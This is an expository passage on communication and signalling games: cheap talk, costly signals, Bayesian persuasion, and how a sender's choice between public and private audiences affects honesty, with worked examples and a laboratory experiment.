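# Manipulation by choosing the audience in communication and signalling games

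## Messages that cost nothing and cannot be checked

A communication game models a situation in which one party knows something that others don't and decides what to tell them before they act. Economists have studied such games since the 1970s, mostly with a single listener. When there are several listeners, the speaker also decides who hears what. For example, a candidate for mayor might write to shopkeepers that she will keep the parking spaces outside their shops, and to a cycling club that she will replace the same spaces with a bike lane. Neither group sees the other's letter, and both vote for her, so at least one group votes for her because of a promise she won't keep.

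Real cases are usually less crude. noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, filed complaints against six German parties over the 2021 federal election, alleging that they used Facebook to pick out potential voters and show them personalised election promises. Such promises need not contradict each other. In the European Data Journalism Network's *How parties court voters online*, the CDU says that it talks to people about the issues that matter to them. That is a fair defence if the messages are consistent, since a candidate can discuss parking with shopkeepers and bike lanes with cyclists without misleading anyone. But a shopkeeper who sees only her own letter cannot tell whether it is consistent with what the cyclists were told.

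### Beliefs, and how a message moves them

The candidate is the *sender*: she has the information and chooses what to say and to whom. The shopkeepers and the cyclists are *receivers*, who hear a message and then act on what they believe. The *state* is the fact that the sender knows and the receivers do not, in this case what she will really do with the parking spaces. Before any message arrives a receiver has a *prior* belief, meaning a probability for each possible state. Afterwards the receiver has a *posterior* belief. A rational receiver gets from one to the other by Bayes' rule:

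P(state, given the message) = P(message, given the state) × P(state) / P(message)

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) give the example of a judge who thinks that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor's investigation always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so in 3 out of 7 cases when the defendant is innocent. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones get a report of guilt. Half of these 60 are guilty, so the judge's posterior after a report of guilt is 0.5. If the report points to innocence, she knows that the defendant is innocent.

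The result depends on the 3 in 7 figure. A judge who believed that the investigation never went wrong would have been certain after reading the same report. To interpret a message, a receiver needs some view of what the sender would have said had the facts been different.

### Signals that cost something

One way to be believed is to do something that would cost a liar too much. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer could tell productive workers from unproductive ones before hiring them. In his example, the less productive workers produce 1 and the more productive ones produce 2. Workers can buy education, which has no effect on their productivity in the example. A level *y* of education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, counting time and strain as well as money.

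Suppose the employer believes that workers with at least *y\** units of education produce 2 and all others produce 1, and pays them accordingly. Workers then have no reason to buy any amount other than zero or *y\**. Less productive workers get 1 without education and 2 − *y\** with it, so they buy none if *y\** is above 1. More productive workers get 2 − *y\**/2 with education, which is better than 1 if *y\** is below 2. At *y\** = 1.5, education would leave a less productive worker with 0.5 and a more productive one with 1.25. When *y\** is between 1 and 2, the employer's belief is therefore correct, because only the more productive workers buy education.

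This is an *equilibrium* because nobody gains by changing their own behaviour, given what everybody else does, and beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. It is *separating* because different states produce different messages, so the receiver learns the state. Education here is a *costly signal*, an act whose cost differs between senders, so that doing it can prove something about the sender. Any *y\** between 1 and 2 works, so there are infinitely many such equilibria. Those with a higher *y\** waste more of the good workers' effort for the same result.

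Spence also found equilibria in which education reveals nothing. Suppose half the workers are of each kind, and the employer pays the average product, 1.5, to everybody with at least 0.4 units of education and 1 to everybody else. Then all the workers get 0.4 units, and the employer cannot tell the two kinds apart. Game theorists call this a *pooling* equilibrium. Separation requires education to cost abler workers less. Spence shows that if it cost both groups the same, it could never carry information in equilibrium. Even the right cost difference may not be enough to separate the groups. If education came only in lumps of one and three units, one unit would not separate them, and three would cost more than the better workers were willing to pay.

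### Talk that costs nothing

The mayoral candidate pays the same postage whatever she promises in her letters, so choosing one promise over another costs her nothing. Her promises are also not binding, and the recipients cannot check them. Messages with these three properties are called *cheap talk*.

Cheap talk can be worth listening to, and Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call the opposite conclusion a verbal confusion. The words are free, but people respond to them, and a listener who acts on a false belief may do something that the speaker dislikes too. In their example, a company called Rayco wants to hire Sally for either a demanding or an undemanding job, and starts with even odds on whether her ability is high or low. Rayco wants the job to fit her ability. If Sally wants the same, because the wrong job would bore her or wear her out, she says how able she is and Rayco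 believes her. This is a separating equilibrium that requires no costly education. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, she claims high ability either way, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

Even the friendly version has another equilibrium. Suppose Rayco ignores everything Sally says. It then always gives her the undemanding job, because with Farrell and Rabin's payoffs it expects 1.5 from that choice and 0.5 from the other. Since nothing Sally says can change the outcome, she has no reason to prefer one message to another and might as well talk at random. If she does, Rayco is right to ignore her. This is a *babbling* equilibrium, the cheap-talk form of pooling. Every cheap-talk game has one, because the argument assumes only that messages don't directly affect payoffs.

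Farrell and Rabin think that babbling, where listeners treat messages as noise, is absurd when the two sides share a language and an interest. Listeners normally start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. This has been hard to capture in formal theory. Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, points out that the standard rules for discarding implausible equilibria in signalling games cannot select among equilibria in cheap talk, and proposes a new rule that can, based on comparing whole equilibria.

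The listener's question is a good one, but only a listener who knows something about what the speaker wants can answer it.

### How much a biased sender can say

Most advisers fall somewhere between the two versions of Sally. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built what has become the standard model of this middle ground, and a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works through its simplest version. The state *t* is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender sees *t* and sends a message. The receiver hears the message and chooses an action *y*. Their payoffs are

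receiver: −(*y* − *t*)²  sender: −(*y* − *t* − *b*)²

so the receiver wants the action to equal the state, and the sender wants it higher than that by *b*, the *bias*. Think of an adviser who always wants rather more military spending than the president does. They agree that a worse threat calls for more money, and disagree about the level. Both of them know *b*.

Complete honesty cannot last here. If the receiver took each report at face value, a sender who saw 0.5 would report 0.5 + *b*. If the receiver knocked something off to compensate, the sender would add that on as well. What rescues communication is vagueness. Let the sender say only "low" when the state is below some cut *c*, and "high" when it is above. The receiver's best action is the average state given the message: *c*/2 after "low" and (*c* + 1)/2 after "high". A sender who sees a state exactly at the cut must be indifferent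 between the two messages, because otherwise senders just to one side of it would switch. That sender's favourite action is *c* + *b*, which therefore has to lie halfway between the two actions:

*c* + *b* = ½ [*c*/2 + (*c* + 1)/2] = *c*/2 + ¼, and so *c* = ½ − 2*b*.

At a bias of 0.1, the cut is at 0.3, and the receiver chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A sender who sees 0.25 wants an action of 0.35, so it would exaggerate a little if it could. But the only way to exaggerate is to say "high", which leads to 0.65. It truthfully says "low" because 0.15 is closer to 0.35.

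Finer vocabularies are possible when the bias is smaller. The same indifference condition, applied at every cut, makes each interval longer than the one before it by 4*b*. With a bias of 0.1, a third message would need intervals exceeding the first by 0.4 and 0.8, which is already more than the whole line from 0 to 1. In general *k* messages fit only if *b* is below 1 / [2*k*(*k* − 1)], which gives 1/4 for two messages, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four. At *b* = 0.25 the single cut reaches zero, and from there upward babbling is all that remains. Some values worked out from these formulas:

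| Bias | Most messages possible | Cuts | Receiver's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 (babbling) | none | 0.083 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.03 | 4 | 0.07, 0.26, 0.57 | 0.010 |

In every row, the intervals get longer as the state gets higher. A sender with an upward bias can be fairly precise about low states, where its report goes against its own interest, but has to be vague about high ones.

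Crawford and Sobel proved that talk takes this partitioned form under much more general assumptions. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (2021) identifies incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and gives a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

The sender's bias does not raise the receiver's action on average. At *b* = 0.1 the receiver hears "low" 30% of the time and "high" 70% of the time, so the average action is 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.5, which equals the average state. The sender would have liked an average of 0.6. The receiver loses information because it hears one of two words instead of the exact number. This vagueness also hurts the sender, whose expected loss is the receiver's plus *b*², or 0.041, compared with 0.093 if they babble. Before seeing the state, the sender would therefore prefer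 the most informative equilibrium, as the receiver does.

This protection holds only on average. On a particular occasion, the receiver's action can still be far from the state (for example, 0.65 when the state is 0.31). The protection also depends on the receiver knowing *b* and which states go with which message. The MIT lecturer tells a student that common knowledge of the bias is an assumption, and that an adviser with unknown political leanings requires a different model.

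### Binding oneself in advance

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender chooses its message after seeing the state, so it cannot bind itself in advance to being candid. *Commitment* is the ability to bind oneself to a messaging rule before learning the state, and *Bayesian persuasion* is the theory of what a sender can achieve with that ability. In the most common version, described by Kamenica (2019), the sender can commit to any distribution of messages as a function of the state.

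The prosecutor above had this power. He chose the investigation beforehand, the judge knew its design, and the law obliged him to report the result. He won 60% of cases, assuming that a judge who is exactly undecided convicts, whereas he would have won 30% with an investigation that always revealed the truth. The judge's belief in guilt still averaged 0.3, as it did at the start (0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3), but the investigation raised it to exactly the 0.5 needed for conviction in as many cases as possible. If he had not been bound to report the actual result, he would have reported guilt every time, and the judge would have ignored him and acquitted.

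Frechette (2017) sorts the main models by whether the sender can commit and whether the receiver can verify messages. Cheap talk has neither feature. Bayesian persuasion adds full commitment. Disclosure games have no commitment, but their messages are verifiable, so a sender can withhold them but not fake them. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other communication game gives the sender more than Bayesian persuasion does, which makes it a useful upper bound. They also list places where commitment is realistic, such as a school's grading policy or a clinical trial whose designers must register it before enrolling anyone. Their list does not include private letters to voters, which lack commitment because the candidate has published no rule about which group gets which promise.

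### What a receiver may not know

People use "lying", "deceiving" and "manipulating" loosely, and the differences matter for what follows. In *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel 2019), whether a message is a lie depends on its accepted meaning, while whether it deceives depends on how the audience interprets it. A message can deceive without being a lie, and both lying and deception can occur in equilibrium. The journal version defines a message as deceptive if it leads to beliefs farther from the truth than another available message would have produced.

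Whether a message deceives then depends on how "farther" is measured. When the biased adviser sees 0.31 and says "high", the receiver's best guess becomes 0.65. "Low" would have made it 0.15, which is closer to the truth, so by this measure the adviser has deceived the receiver. But "low" would also have convinced the receiver that the state was below 0.3, ruling out the true state, so by another reasonable measure "high" was more accurate. Whether deception does harm is a separate question. Sobel (2024), in *On the Relationship Between Damage and Deception*, pairs each of several definitions of deception with a class of preferences for which deceiving a player is equivalent to harming that player.

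From here on, *manipulation* has a narrower sense. It means obtaining an action through messages that work only because receivers do not know the sender's aims or who else heard what. The adviser with a known bias does not manipulate in this sense, however vague the advice. The prosecutor does not either, because his method works on a judge who understands it completely, although Kamenica and Gentzkow speak of his intent to manipulate. The mayoral candidate does manipulate, because she would lose her advantage if either group saw both letters.

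The candidate's voters don't know the state, like every receiver in this section, but rational receivers can allow for that. They may also not know her aims. A shopkeeper who assumes that the candidate shares her interests will take the letter at face value, as a *naive receiver* does with any message, and the averaging argument no longer applies to her. Finally, voters may not know what other people heard, a problem that could not arise in the models so far because each had only one receiver. A *public message* reaches every receiver, and each knows that the others heard it. A *private message* reaches one receiver, who does not see what the others got. In the German case, the European Data Journalism Network reports that Facebook refused to publish the exact targeting of political adverts. A voter there could know that a party wanted her vote and would shade its promises to get it, yet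 have no way to find out what it had promised her neighbour.

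## Speaking to two audiences in public or in private

The mayoral candidate could announce her plan for the parking spaces at a joint meeting of shopkeepers and cyclists, instead of writing to each group, so that both hear the same promise. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows when addressing both audiences together makes a sender more honest and when it makes her less honest. The receivers in the paper are rational and know what the sender wants, so she cannot rely on them being naive.

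### When honesty pays

There are two states, 1 and 2, and two receivers, Q and R. Each receiver chooses between two actions, wants the one that matches the state, and doesn't care what the other receiver does. The sender gets *v*₁ if Q chooses correctly in state 1 and *v*₂ if Q chooses correctly in state 2. Likewise, it gets *w*₁ if R chooses correctly in state 1 and *w*₂ if R chooses correctly in state 2. It gets nothing from a wrong choice, and its total payoff is the sum of what it gets from the two receivers. Any of the four numbers can be negative, in which case the sender would rather that receiver chose wrongly in that state.

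Suppose Q hears the sender in private and believes the message. The sender gets *v*₁ from telling the truth in state 1, *v*₂ from telling the truth in state 2, and 0 from lying in either state. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium if *v*₁ and *v*₂ are both at least zero. The same condition applies to *w*₁ and *w*₂ when the sender talks privately with R. In public, a lie misleads both receivers, so the sender adds the two payoffs in each state, and honesty requires both *v*₁ + *w*₁ and *v*₂ + *w*₂ to be at least zero. Babbling remains an equilibrium in every forum.

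If the sender can be honest with each receiver in private, all four numbers are at least zero. Both sums are then at least zero, so the sender can also be honest in public. The converse fails because a sum can be positive when one of its terms is negative. A sender may gain more from one receiver's correct choice than it loses from the other's, so it can be honest in public even though it could not be honest with the second receiver in private.

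That leaves five possible cases, shown here with numbers that produce each of them:

| Case | *v*₁, *v*₂ | *w*₁, *w*₂ | Sums | Honest with Q alone | Honest with R alone | Honest in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| One-sided discipline | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | 2, 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Mutual discipline | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | no | no | yes |
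| Subversion | 1, 1 | −3, 1 | −2, 2 | yes | no | no |
| No communication | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | −2, −2 | no | no | no |

A retailer knows in which of two towns it will open a shop. Its supplier (Q) wants to build a warehouse in the same town, and a competitor (R) wants to open there too. The retailer gains 3 if the supplier picks the right town and loses 1 if the competitor does. If the retailer spoke to the competitor privately, the competitor would be wise to ignore the message. But the competitor can trust a public announcement, because a lie would also send the supplier to the wrong town, and the retailer would forgo 3 to avoid losing 1. This is called one-sided discipline, and it holds as long as the retailer's loss from the competitor's arrival is no more than 3.

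Now suppose the supplier's choice is worth only 1 to the retailer. The competitor would cost the retailer 3 in town 1, but in town 2 it would attract extra shoppers worth 1. When the retailer is heading for town 1, a truthful announcement leaves it with 1 − 3 = −2, so it would say "town 2" and get 0. It would also say "town 2" when that was true, so the announcement carries no information, whereas the supplier could have relied on a private conversation. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. They suggest it explains why letters of recommendation are private, since a writer may be less frank if the subject will read the letter. Treaty negotiators who had to make every statement in public might likewise do nothing but posture.

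Mutual discipline is the case closest to the mayoral candidate. Let state 1 be that she will keep the parking spaces and state 2 that she will build the bike lane. Shopkeepers want to vote for her only in state 1, and cyclists only in state 2. She would like both groups' votes either way. But suppose a group's support is worth 3 to her if she really is on its side and only 1 if she isn't, perhaps because disappointed supporters desert her later. A private promise to either group is worthless, since she would make it whatever she intended. At a joint meeting she can win over only one group, and she prefers the one she won't disappoint. Both groups can therefore believe what she says there. (The table has −1 where the candidate loses a vote worth 1, because the model counts a receiver's wrong choice as zero.)

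This depends on support being worth more when the promise is true. Farrell and Gibbons say only that a politician who always wants votes *may* be credible in public. If a vote is worth the same to her in both states, the conditions above hold only when the two groups' support is worth exactly the same. Otherwise she will promise the more valuable group what it wants whichever state is true, even at the joint meeting, so nobody should believe her. A public forum prevents her from making contradictory promises, but she can still lie to everyone. The model also assumes that she values each group's support separately, so it doesn't cover a candidate who needs only a majority and can ignore other voters.

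In this model, the candidate's private letters don't change how anyone votes, because voters who know her aims ignore them.

### When the sender prefers to reveal nothing

Even a sender who could be honest in public may not want to be. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss who knows which of two employees will be promoted. Each employee wants to stay if she will get the promotion and take a job elsewhere if she won't. The boss would like to keep both.

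Suppose staying is worth 3 to an employee who is in line for the promotion, leaving is worth 1 to one who isn't, and the wrong choice is worth nothing to either. If each has an even chance of promotion, staying is worth 1.5 on average and leaving 0.5, so both stay if the boss tells them nothing. The boss has the same payoffs as in the mutual discipline case. An honest public announcement would be credible, and would bring him 3 from the employee who stays and −1 from the one who leaves, or 2 in total. If he says nothing, both stay and he gets 3. Saying nothing keeps both employees whenever each one's chance of promotion is between 1/4 and 3/4. Outside that range, one of them would leave unless the boss reassured her.

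Silence can be better for the boss than honesty here because no single announcement would make both employees stay. If he tells them nothing, each acts as if she were the one in line. Farrell and Gibbons call such a game incoherent. In a coherent game, uninformed receivers would both act as if they believed in the same state. The sender could get the same result by announcing that state, so an honest equilibrium, which lets the sender choose between two announcements, cannot leave the sender worse off than silence. The boss also gains nothing from silence when he could be honest with each employee in private. With one-sided discipline, he may prefer silence on average, but he never prefers it in both states.

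Farrell and Gibbons also ask whether silence would last. In a coherent game where honesty is possible, the sender could interrupt the babbling by unexpectedly saying, "The state is 2, and I would have no reason to persuade you of this if it were false." The receivers can check this argument against what they know of the sender's payoffs, so they should accept it. The boss could make a similar speech but does not want to. His employees cannot infer anything from his silence, since he would keep quiet whichever of them he had chosen.

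The employee who stays for a promotion she won't get is worse off than if she had known. But the boss does not manipulate her in the sense used here, because she knows exactly what he wants and knows that her colleague has heard no more than she has.

### Choosing the forum after learning the state

The sender may also get to choose between public and private talk. If it must choose before learning the state, Farrell and Gibbons expect it to pick a forum where honesty is possible, at least in coherent games. With mutual discipline, it would speak in public, and with subversion, it would speak privately to the receiver who can trust it. In an incoherent game, the sender may refuse to speak in public because the receivers would believe it.

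A sender who chooses the forum after learning the state reveals something about the state by that choice. If the candidate called a joint meeting only when she meant to keep the parking spaces, a cyclist invited to a private chat would know about the bike lane before she spoke. Farrell and Gibbons left this case open, remarking that with two states, if the choice of forum revealed the state, the sender would have nothing left to say.

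In *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, a master's thesis at Central European University, McLean (2008) proved that with two states the sender gains nothing by waiting to learn the state before choosing between public and private speech. Suppose it speaks publicly in state 1 and privately in state 2. Both receivers see which forum it chooses, so both learn the state, and the sender gets *v*₁ + *w*₁ in state 1 and *v*₂ + *w*₂ in state 2. If both sums are at least zero, it could get the same payoffs by always speaking in public. If either sum is negative, the sender would switch forums in that state, mislead both receivers and get 0, so the plan is not an equilibrium.

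The proof assumes that both receivers know whether the talk is public or private. This is realistic for a press conference or a scheduled meeting, but not for the candidate's letters if the cyclists don't know that the shopkeepers got one.

With three states, waiting can be worthwhile. In McLean's example, a firm deals with a credit market and with a rival that might enter its business. Suppose the firm is very strong, middling or weak, and both receivers assume it is middling if they learn nothing. The following numbers fit McLean's conditions. If the credit market judges the firm correctly, the firm gains 1 when it is very strong, 2 when it is middling and 1 when it is weak. If the rival judges it correctly, the firm gains 2 when it is very strong, but loses 1 when it is middling and 2 when it is weak. A wrong judgement by either receiver brings the firm neither gain nor loss from that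 receiver.

| The firm speaks | Payoff if very strong | Payoff if middling | Payoff if weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in private | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always in public | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| In public only if very strong | 3 | 1 | 1 |

In private, the credit market can trust the firm completely, but the rival can't trust it at all. In public, both can believe the firm when it says that it is very strong, but it cannot credibly say whether it is middling or weak. The firm gets the better result in every state if it speaks publicly when it is very strong and privately otherwise. A middling or weak firm has no reason to imitate a very strong one, since the market and the rival would both misjudge it and it would get 0 instead of 1.

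With three states, a sender may also be able to convey something to each receiver in private but nothing in public, which is impossible with two states. McLean calls this mutual subversion and gives the example of an organiser looking for sponsors, with Hungarian homelessness policy as one possible setting. The project may be a ban on begging in the city centre, redirection to shelters, or job training. Both sponsors accept shelters, but one favours the ban and would try to sabotage training, while the other favours training and would try to sabotage the ban. Suppose that help from a sponsor who prepares for the right project is worth 1, sabotage is worth −2, and nothing is gained or lost if a sponsor prepares for the wrong project.

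In private, the organiser can tell the sponsor who favours the ban either "it's the ban" or "it isn't the ban". After "it isn't the ban", this sponsor prepares for shelters if it thinks shelters are more likely than training. The organiser can talk to the other sponsor about training in the same way. In public, an organiser with a ban or training project would rather conceal it, because it would get 1 − 2 = −1 if both sponsors knew. The only possible public messages left are "it's shelters" and "it isn't shelters". If both sponsors think training is more likely after "it isn't shelters" and prepare for it, an organiser with a training project loses 1, so it would say "it's shelters" instead. Only babbling is then left in public.

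This is consistent with Farrell and Gibbons's result. *Complete* honesty with each receiver in private still implies that complete honesty is possible in public, whatever the number of states. The organiser's private talk was only partly revealing, and revealed a different project to each sponsor.

### Talk that is partly honest

Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, examined partial honesty more thoroughly by adding a second receiver to Crawford and Sobel's model. Their main examples use the same state *t* and squared losses as before. The sender wants both receivers to choose action *t*. Each receiver wants its action to exceed *t* by its own bias, *b*₁ or *b*₂, which may be negative.

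In private, the sender tells each receiver as much as it would if the other did not exist. A bias of 1/4 or more in either direction therefore leaves only babbling. In public, the sender behaves as if it faced one receiver with the average of the two biases. To see why, suppose that a public message leads both receivers to estimate the state at *m*. They choose *m* + *b*₁ and *m* + *b*₂, and the sender loses

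(*m* + *b*₁ − *t*)² + (*m* + *b*₂ − *t*)² = 2(*m* + *b̄* − *t*)² + ½(*b*₁ − *b*₂)²

where *b̄* is the average bias. No message can change the last term, so only the average matters to what the sender says.

With biases of 0 and 1/2, a sender speaking privately reveals the state to the unbiased receiver and nothing to the other. In public, the average bias of 1/4 is what matters, and it is large enough that the sender can reveal nothing to either receiver, so the sender prefers to speak privately. With biases of −1/2 and 1/2, the sender can reveal nothing in private, because it would understate the state to one receiver and overstate it to the other. In public, the average bias is zero, so the sender can report the state exactly. Goltsman and Pavlov write that speaking publicly lets the sender commit "not to tell each receiver a different lie". This is a much weaker commitment than the prosecutor's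 in Bayesian persuasion, since the sender can still tell both receivers the same lie.

In intermediate cases, the sender must choose between giving one receiver precise information and giving both vaguer information. When one receiver is unbiased and the other has a bias between 1/4 and 1/2, the unbiased receiver learns everything in private and the other learns nothing, while in public both hear the same one of two possible messages. The sender does better in public when the bias is close to 1/4 and in private when it is close to 1/2. From the formulas, the switch comes at about 0.29. When the bias is below 1/4, the better forum changes back and forth as more messages become possible in one forum or the other.

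More generally, private talk is at least as good for the sender if the receivers' biases are extreme on average. Public talk is better if the biases are moderate on average but far apart. If they are moderate and fairly similar, either may be better, and if they are identical, the two forums are equivalent. Mutual subversion cannot occur in this model, because two small biases have a small average. Koessler showed in 2008 that it can occur when senders can prove their claims.

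### Combining public and private talk

A sender can sometimes do better by combining public and private statements than by using either alone. In Goltsman and Pavlov's first example, the biases are 0 and 1/4. The sender publicly announces "low" if the state is below about 0.73 and "high" if it is above. After "high", the sender also privately tells the unbiased receiver the exact state; otherwise it says nothing more. The sender's expected loss is 0.129, compared with 0.135 in the best public equilibrium and 0.146 in the best private one.

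Withholding the exact state from the unbiased receiver makes the announcement credible, even though this receiver wants just what the sender wants. The sender is tempted to say "low" to restrain the other receiver, who always acts too high. But saying "low" leaves the unbiased receiver with only a rough guess, so a sender who sees a high state loses something by saying it. If the unbiased receiver learned the exact state whatever the sender announced, the announcement would matter only to the biased receiver, whose bias is too large for it to believe anything.

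The announcement must be public for the same reason. At a state of 0.73, a sender with two private channels would tell the unbiased receiver the exact number and the biased receiver "low". The biased receiver would then choose 0.62 instead of 1.12, which is closer to what the sender wants. A public announcement prevents this because both receivers hear the same message.

Goltsman and Pavlov's second example has two identical receivers, each with a bias of 1/4. Neither public nor private talk alone conveys anything to them, but the sender can inform them by combining the two. The sender announces publicly whether the state is extreme (below 0.02 or above 0.93) or in between. If it is extreme, the sender privately tells one receiver which end it is at and leaves the other to guess. This lowers the sender's expected loss from 0.292 to 0.266. A sender who sees a middling state might want to pass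 it off as very low, but is deterred because the receiver left guessing would assume that an extreme state was probably high and choose 0.99. Goltsman and Pavlov compare this to a firm that schedules a meeting with its lender only when business is very good or very bad. The shareholders can see that there is a meeting, but not what the firm says there.

Both examples work only if the sender withholds information that it may later want to share. In the first example, after the sender announces "low", it and the unbiased receiver would both gain from talking further in private. If the biased receiver expected them to do so, the announcement would lose its credibility. Goltsman and Pavlov acknowledge that such an equilibrium may seem unnatural. They reply that they are studying which outcomes are possible, and that some senders, such as a firm with thousands of shareholders, cannot talk privately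 to everyone.

### Two audiences in the laboratory

In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov (2010) tested Farrell and Gibbons's five cases on 48 Princeton students, in four sessions of twelve. In each round a computer tossed a fair coin and showed the result to the sender, who sent the message "heads" or "tails". Each receiver then chose between two actions. The students played 18 rounds in pairs and then 20 rounds in threes, where both receivers got the same message. Partners and roles changed every round. Students earned a dollar for every 25 points, plus $10 for turning up, for a total of between $24.80 and $33.20. The students knew which game they were playing, so they could work out what the sender wanted.

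Each three-person game combined two of the pair games, so Battaglini and Makarov could measure what a second receiver changed. In the mutual discipline game, each receiver got 10 points for acting correctly on the coin. The sender got extra points if the first receiver acted as if the coin showed tails (10 after heads, 20 after tails) and if the second acted as if it showed heads (20 after heads, 10 after tails). A public lie would therefore earn the sender 10 points less than the truth, whichever way the coin fell.

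The table gives the sender's gain, in points, when a receiver acts correctly instead of wrongly, after heads and after tails. In theory, senders who speak in public always tell the truth in the first three games, and in the last two they send random messages, which are true 50% of the time.

| Three-person game | Gain from receiver 1 | Gain from receiver 2 | Truth told to 1 alone | Truth told to 2 alone | Truth told in public | Receiver 1 believed public message | Receiver 2 believed public message |
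|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 10, 10 | 25, 25 | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| One-sided discipline | 25, 25 | −15, −15 | 96% | 72% | 92% | 97% | 17% |
| Mutual discipline | −10, 20 | 20, −10 | 43% | 63% | 94% | 95% | 92% |
| Subversion | 10, 10 | −15, −15 | 97% | 72% | 80% | 22% | 69% |
| No communication | −15, −15 | −20, −20 | 72% | 63% | 56% | 55% | 70% |

Senders responded to the second receiver much as the theory predicts. Mutual discipline had the clearest effect, raising truth-telling from 43% and 63% in the pair games to 94% in public. For each of the five games, Battaglini and Makarov compared the public version with both of its pair games. The theory's predictions held in all ten comparisons for senders and in eight for receivers. A prediction of no change counted as correct if they found no significant change.

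The theory predicted the directions of the effects better than their levels. Senders were often more honest than predicted. In the pair game where they gained 15 points if the receiver chose wrongly, they told the truth 72% of the time. In the subversion game, truth-telling fell only to 80%, while the theory predicted 50%. Receivers were too trusting in the two pair games that make up mutual discipline, where they believed 81% and 85% of messages that they should have ignored in theory. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that the conflict was harder to spot in these games because it arose in only one of the two states.

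The largest departure was in the one-sided discipline game. Receiver 2 could safely believe the sender, who had more to gain from informing receiver 1 than from misleading receiver 2. Senders told the truth 92% of the time, yet receiver 2 believed only 17% of the messages. Battaglini and Makarov attribute this to receivers looking at their own conflict with the sender and overlooking the other receiver. That can only be part of the explanation, because receivers who faced the same conflict in a pair believed 56% of messages. In the public game, they mostly acted on the opposite of what the sender said, rather than just ignoring it. In the subversion game, receiver 1 believed only 22% of messages, although its interests were the same as the sender's. If it had overlooked receiver 2, it would have believed nearly all of them.

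Mistakes became less common over the 20 three-person rounds, and fell fastest in games where a receiver's own relationship with the sender suggested the wrong conclusion about the game as a whole. Battaglini and Makarov write that these mistakes tend to disappear with experience, but their estimates suggest a slower decline. For receiver 2, such games added about 0.59 to the gap between actual and predicted behaviour in the first round, and still added about 0.23 in the twentieth.

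## Receivers who do not know what the sender wants

The students in Battaglini and Makarov's experiment knew what every choice was worth to the sender. Voters, patients and investors rarely know this about their advisers. Some take into account that an adviser may have their own aims, and others believe what they hear. A sender can mislead both groups, though by different means.

### A sender who may be honest

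Suppose shopkeepers think that a candidate for mayor will keep the parking spaces (state 1) with probability *p*. She is honest with probability *h*. Otherwise she tells shopkeepers that she will keep the spaces whatever she intends. By Bayes' rule, a shopkeeper who hears the promise "1" should believe it with probability

P(state 1, given "1") = *p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)]

If *p* = 0.4 and *h* = 0.5, then out of 100 candidates, 40 will keep the spaces, and all of them say so. Of the 60 who won't, 30 admit it and 30 promise to keep them anyway. Shopkeepers hear 70 promises, of which 40 are true, so they believe that a candidate who promises to keep the spaces will do so with probability 40/70, or 0.571. If they vote for anybody who is more likely than not to keep the spaces, a dishonest candidate always gets their votes, even though they know that half of all candidates are dishonest.

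The shopkeepers' beliefs are still right on average, since 0.7 × 0.571 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.4, but they are wrong about each type of candidate. Shopkeepers always give a dishonest candidate a 57% chance of keeping the spaces, when the true chance is 40%. They give an honest candidate a 23% chance on average, because they discount true promises along with false ones.

At *p* = 0.4, dishonest candidates win these votes as long as at least a third of candidates are honest. At *p* = 0.3, at least 4/7 must be honest, so at most 3/7 can be dishonest. The prosecutor's investigation has the same 3/7 fraction, but he needed commitment to make it credible, while a dishonest candidate doesn't because shopkeepers cannot tell her from an honest one.

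### Good news is harder to prove than bad news

In this example, shopkeepers fully believe a candidate who says she will remove the parking spaces, because no dishonest candidate would say it. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, found a similar asymmetry among financial analysts whose incentives investors don't know. Any uncertainty about those incentives prevents analysts from revealing everything they know. Under certain conditions, an analyst whose interests match the investor's can credibly convey bad news about a stock, but never good news.

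A simplified version shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a stock's value is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The analyst is honest with probability *h*. An honest analyst wants the investor's estimate to be correct, and a dishonest one wants it to be as high as possible. Suppose also that honest analysts report the exact value up to some cut *c* and say "high" above it, while dishonest analysts always say "high". The estimate after "high" must then equal *c*. If it were higher, honest analysts with values just above *c* would rather report *c*. If it were lower, dishonest analysts would report *c* instead of saying "high".

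An honest analyst says "high" with probability 1 − *c*, when the value averages (1 + *c*)/2. A dishonest one says it always, when the value averages ½. Averaging over both and setting the result equal to *c* gives

*hc*² − 2*c* + 1 = 0, and so *c* = [1 − √(1 − *h*)] / *h*

When half the analysts are honest, the limit *c* is 0.59, so an honest analyst who knows that a stock is worth 0.95 cannot get the investor's estimate above 0.59. The limit is 0.76 when 90% are honest, and only 0.91 when 99% are. Honest analysts can report exact values below the limit, because dishonest analysts don't want to imitate them there.

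Morgan and Stocken's analysts have a more moderate bias. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) describes the equilibrium in Morgan and Stocken's model as revealing low values exactly and dividing high ones into intervals. Morgan and Stocken argue that the broad categories brokerages use to rank stocks can arise in this way.

### Building a reputation and spending it

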